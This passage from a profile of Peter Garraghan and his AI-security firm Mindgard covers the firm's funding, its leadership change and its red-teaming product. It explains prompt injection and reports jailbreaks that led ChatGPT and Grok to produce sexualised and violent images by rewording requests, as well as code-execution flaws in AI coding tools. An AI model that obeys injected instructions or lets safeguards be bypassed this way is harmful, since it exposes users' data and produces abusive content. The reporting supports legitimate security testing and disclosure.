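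Garraghan's study was part of the research behind the code, but its influence is hard to isolate because the government response cites the research collection as a whole. Many of his 45 recommendations also came from guidance that the NCSC and others had already published, so the government could have taken the same measures directly from that guidance.

DSIT later asked Lancaster for another review of AI security, this time of the academic research. Nick Race, a professor of networked systems, led the review and wrote it with Edward Austin and Tessa Wilkie. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* doesn't mention Garraghan.

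Race's team used automated methods to find more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020, and measured which topics had received little attention. They identified five gaps:

- proving that nobody has tampered with an AI system's data
- securing the infrastructure that AI systems run on
- protecting users from false or malicious output, and systems from their users
- tracing how outside suppliers developed and trained their models
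- disposing of AI systems safely

The team also found large gaps in research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Counting papers, as the team did, suits a search for neglected topics, but it can't show whether a defence works in a live system, and that was the evidence Garraghan had found missing.

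## Mindgard and his present roles

### Founding

Garraghan founded Mindgard in May 2022, while the first PINCH project was still running. He gives that month in Entrepreneur UK's *Is AI Security the Next Frontier in Tech?*, and *Company Overview for MINDGARD LTD (14120558)*, from the UK's official company register, Companies House, dates the incorporation to 20 May 2022.

For some months the company probably existed mainly on paper. In January 2023, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Cyber Innovation Series 2022/23* described a team at Lancaster that was still looking for investors to help the idea "grow into a company". The same profile calls Garraghan a professor, so he probably rose from lecturer to professor between December 2020 and January 2023.

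His co-founders were Steve Street and Neeraj Suri, the Lancaster professor who co-wrote the PINCH paper. Lancaster University's 2023 account, which is the fullest and the closest to the events, lists Garraghan as chief executive and chief technology officer, Suri as CSO (probably chief scientific officer), and Street as CRO and COO (usually chief revenue officer and chief operating officer). In summer 2025, Mindgard named only Garraghan and Street as co-founders, and the leadership page in its *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents* now gives only Garraghan the title of founder.

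Mindgard got early support from CyberASAP, a government-funded programme that helps academics turn cyber security research into products. It was one of 15 finalists chosen to present to investors in London on 22 February 2023, and it graduated from the programme that year. Lancaster University, Innovate UK, an EPSRC fund for putting research to use, and start-up programmes at Nvidia and Microsoft also supported the company. Mindgard has since reported flaws in both Nvidia's and Microsoft's products.

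### What Mindgard sells

Mindgard's main product is software for AI red teaming, which means attacking an AI system with permission to find its weaknesses before others do. At a bank with a chatbot that can look up customers' accounts, for example, the software would first find the AI systems the bank runs, including any that staff have adopted without telling the security team. It would then send the chatbot questions to determine how the chatbot behaves, what data it can reach and which other programs it can operate.

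Next, the software picks attacks that suit this chatbot and runs them automatically. One common attack is prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into text the AI reads, hoping it will follow them. If the chatbot reveals another customer's balance, the software reports the weakness with evidence and advice on fixing it. While the chatbot is in use, the last part of the product filters suspicious inputs and outputs and helps the bank tighten the chatbot's standing instructions.

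Security companies have long tested websites by attacking them while they run. In *Mindgard*, an early 2025 interview with Pulse 2.0, Garraghan said his company was the first to apply this method to AI. He argued that some weaknesses appear only when all the parts of a system work together. A bank's model, for instance, might be harmless on its own but dangerous once it can open customer records.

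The company's figures for its product have varied. The January 2023 profile said the software tested against thousands of attack scenarios and did six to nine months of expert work in 60 seconds. Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd*, a later case study, mentions hundreds of scenarios, yet also calls the company's attack library the world's largest. Neither account gives the number of weaknesses the software misses, which matters more to a customer than the number of attacks.

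Infosecurity Europe, a trade show, named Mindgard the UK's most innovative small cyber security company in 2024. In May 2025 the company won Cyber Den, a contest at the government's CyberUK conference, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *CyberASAP alumni take first and third place at Cyber Den* (2025). Entrants win by pitching to judges, so the prize is better evidence of a good business case than of accurate software.

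In August 2026, Mindgard (2026) described its product as the first to exploit a "newly discovered psycho-technical attack surface". An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try to get into a system. "Psycho-technical" is the company's own term, which it doesn't define in the announcement. Mindgard comes closest to explaining it in a statement of its philosophy, where it describes AI behaviour as a new way in for attackers. That is, an attacker can use language to mislead an AI system, much as a fraudster misleads a person, and then use the system's technical connections to steal data or run programs.

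### Funding and customers

Mindgard has announced three rounds of investment. The first was a £3 million seed round from IQ Capital and Lakestar. Tech.eu's *UK-based Mindgard tackles security for the AI space with £3M* (2023) reported the round on 5 September 2023 without naming a lead investor.

In December 2024, .406 Ventures led an $8 million round, joined by Atlantic Bridge, Willowtree Investments and the two earlier investors. The money was partly for expansion into the United States. Endole's *Mindgard Ltd*, which republishes filings from the company register, shows that the company issued new shares on 17 December. Greg Dracon, a partner at .406 Ventures, joined the board the same day.

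Mindgard announced its third and largest round, a $30 million Series A, on 12 August 2026. Album VC led it, with Karma Ventures and four of the earlier investors. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* calls it one of the largest Series A investments in a UK cyber security company but gives no figures for comparison.

The three rounds total about $42 million. Mindgard may also have received other investment, because CyberASAP's co-director said in May 2025 that it had raised $14 million since graduating, about $2 million more than the first two rounds provided.

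Mindgard was still small when the second round closed. Its 2024 accounts show 11 employees, up from five a year earlier, and £7 million in the bank, but don't include a sales figure.

Without sales figures, the company's size is hard to judge from outside. In 2023 Garraghan said that "key intelligence organisations around the world" were using the product. By August 2026 Mindgard claimed many of the Fortune 2000, its term for the biggest companies, as customers, and a partner at Karma Ventures said that some of them relied on it. These statements don't include any customer's name, and everyone who made them had a financial interest in the company. The investments are better evidence because the investors risked their funds' money, but they show expected demand rather than present sales.

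### The change of chief executive and his present posts

Garraghan ran the company until autumn 2025. On 7 October, Mindgard (2025) announced that James Brear had become chief executive and that Garraghan was now Chief Science Officer, focusing on long-term research. Brear had run three other technology companies, most recently Swimlane, which sells software that automates security work. The register shows that he joined the board on 15 September and Street left it on 3 October.

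Mindgard set up its US headquarters in Boston at the same time, so the investors may have wanted an experienced American manager. The change was announced as a way to expand the business, with no mention of who proposed it.

At the end of 2025, Endole listed Garraghan as the only person with significant control of Mindgard. In UK company law, this usually means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes. The Series A has probably reduced his stake since then.

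As of December 2026, Garraghan's Lancaster University profile lists him as Professor in Distributed Systems, Director of the Secure AI Laboratory, and Founder and Chief Science Officer of Mindgard. Mindgard's leadership page gives the same company title. The university profile still lists him as an EPSRC Fellow, although the fellowship's end date was May 2026.

Other descriptions of him are out of date or wrong. A trade directory entry on SourceSecurity.com, *Peter Garraghan*, calls him Mindgard's chief executive and a former professor at Lancaster. He is no longer chief executive, and he never left his post at Lancaster. In April 2026, six months after Brear took over as chief executive, an interview in *Security* magazine introduced Garraghan as chief executive and chief technology officer.

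### Flaws in other companies' products

Mindgard also looks for security flaws in widely used AI products and reports them to the makers. In its Series A announcement, the company says it has found and publicly disclosed more than 150 "high-impact" flaws. The count is the company's own, and SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026) attributes it to Mindgard.

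According to Mindgard's *Disclosures*, the company had reported 156 flaws in 38 products from 24 organisations. The makers had accepted 132 of them as valid (85%) and fixed 98 (63%). The number accepted is the most useful figure because it required somebody outside Mindgard to agree, although Mindgard itself reports it. The total includes flaws whose details the company has not yet published, so not all 156 are publicly disclosed. The "175+" on the company's leadership page may also include unpublished flaws.

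Aaron Portnoy, who found the best-known flaws in coding tools, joined Mindgard in 2025 as head of research after more than 20 years in security, and is now its chief product officer. On 19 November 2025 he reported a flaw in Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, that could let a malicious project run code on a developer's computer. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits him with the discovery and notes that the problem persisted after a complete reinstallation. In Briefly's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity*, Portnoy says he could find no setting to prevent it. Google logged the report in its issue tracker.

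The flaw in Cursor, another AI coding tool, led to a public argument. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in June 2026, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. In December 2025 Mindgard privately told Cursor that opening a malicious project on Windows could run an attacker's program without warning. The flaw was still there seven months later, and Portnoy published the details in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* on 14 July 2026.

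Cursor replied in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that the flaw fell outside its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding faults. It argued that customers are responsible for deciding which projects to open, and that a setting called Workspace Trust could protect those who handle untrusted ones. But it accepted that it should have answered Mindgard sooner.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* objects that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard has the better argument, because developers often open unfamiliar projects to check whether they are safe, and a warning that depends on their already knowing the answer is little help. Mindgard acknowledges that whether Cursor owed anyone a bounty is a separate question.

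Cursor fixed the flaw in August 2026, within seven weeks of Portnoy's article. Publication probably sped up the fix, but it also gave attackers the details while users were still at risk.

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) says that users could get around OpenAI's safeguards and use ChatGPT to make sexualised images of invented and real people. Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January 2026 and published the finding on 19 February. According to a BBC report republished by Capital FM, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers later showed the BBC a new image made by another method.

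That report, from June 2026, was mainly about a second finding, a prompt that made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images even though it didn't specify a subject. The researchers had told OpenAI about it in May and received only an automated reply. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. MyJoyOnline, which also carried the report, quotes the company as saying it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers said the prompt still got past these safeguards with small changes.

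A month later, Mindgard reported a similar problem in Grok, a chatbot made by SpaceXAI, though the evidence is more mixed. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the researchers provided a video of the method working, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the same prompt. Mindgard said the method can take several attempts. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios.

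Garraghan spoke to reporters about both chatbots and said of each that more testing would probably turn up worse images. The reports attribute the findings to Mindgard's researchers as a group, so they are not evidence of his personal work.

These findings also fit poorly with the company's own priorities. In its statement of philosophy, Mindgard complains that much AI red teaming concentrates on harmful content that has little to do with real security threats, but harmful content brought the company much of its press coverage in 2026.

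### His case for specialist testing

In Lancaster University's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security*, Garraghan said that "all software has security risks, and AI is no exception," but that these risks appear differently in AI. He argues for testing AI separately for this reason.

In a 2025 ITSPmagazine podcast interview, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Garraghan advised managers to replace the word "AI" with "software" and then ask what the risks are. He said that every attack on AI he had seen so far had its roots in an older kind of attack.

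One of his examples was SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases. An attacker types a database command into a box meant for something else, such as a name, and a badly written program runs it. Prompt injection does the same thing with instructions in ordinary language. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. That fix doesn't work for a language model, which takes in both as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

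Testing is also harder because users can type almost anything, the same input can produce different answers, and nobody can check a neural network line by line as they would ordinary code. General-purpose models also have abilities the customer doesn't need. Garraghan gave the example of a company that only wants help writing emails but gets a model that can also write songs, encode text and use several languages. An attacker may be able to exploit any of these abilities, so the company has to test them all.

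In the *Security* magazine interview *How Should Effective AI Red Teams Operate?* (Alger, 2026), Garraghan criticised the common shortcut of asking a model some harmful questions and checking that it refuses. Real attackers keep trying, change their approach and look for weaknesses in the data and programs around the model. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, a single test would miss it 98% of the time, but an attacker who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). A few refusals, like those Axios got from Grok, are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

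This may seem to conflict with Garraghan's argument in the DSIT study that much ordinary security practice applies to AI. His wording has varied. He told the podcast's listeners that the attacks had familiar roots, and a year later he told Alger that AI had introduced "a new class of security problem".

The two positions are consistent if the first is about protecting a system and the second is about testing it. The bank described earlier should limit its chatbot to the logged-in customer's records. This is ordinary access control, and it works however an attacker words a request, as long as the bank enforces it outside the model. But to find out whether an attacker can use the chatbot to get around the limit, the bank needs testers who know how to manipulate a language model. Garraghan came close to saying this in the podcast, when he told security professionals that their skills still apply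 but that they need new tools, training and procedures.

This is a good argument for specialist methods, but a weaker one for buying them from a specialist company, since an existing security team could learn them or a general security company could add them to its products. Mindgard's claim of a "newly discovered" attack surface also goes further than Garraghan did in the podcast, where he warned against hype and treating AI as if it were human.

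Mindgard's discoveries support both halves of his view. The company says the flaw in Cursor is of a type that had appeared in other developer tools for years and already had a well-understood fix, so ordinary software testing could have caught it. The ChatGPT findings are better evidence for specialist testing, because the researchers got past the safeguards by rewording their requests.
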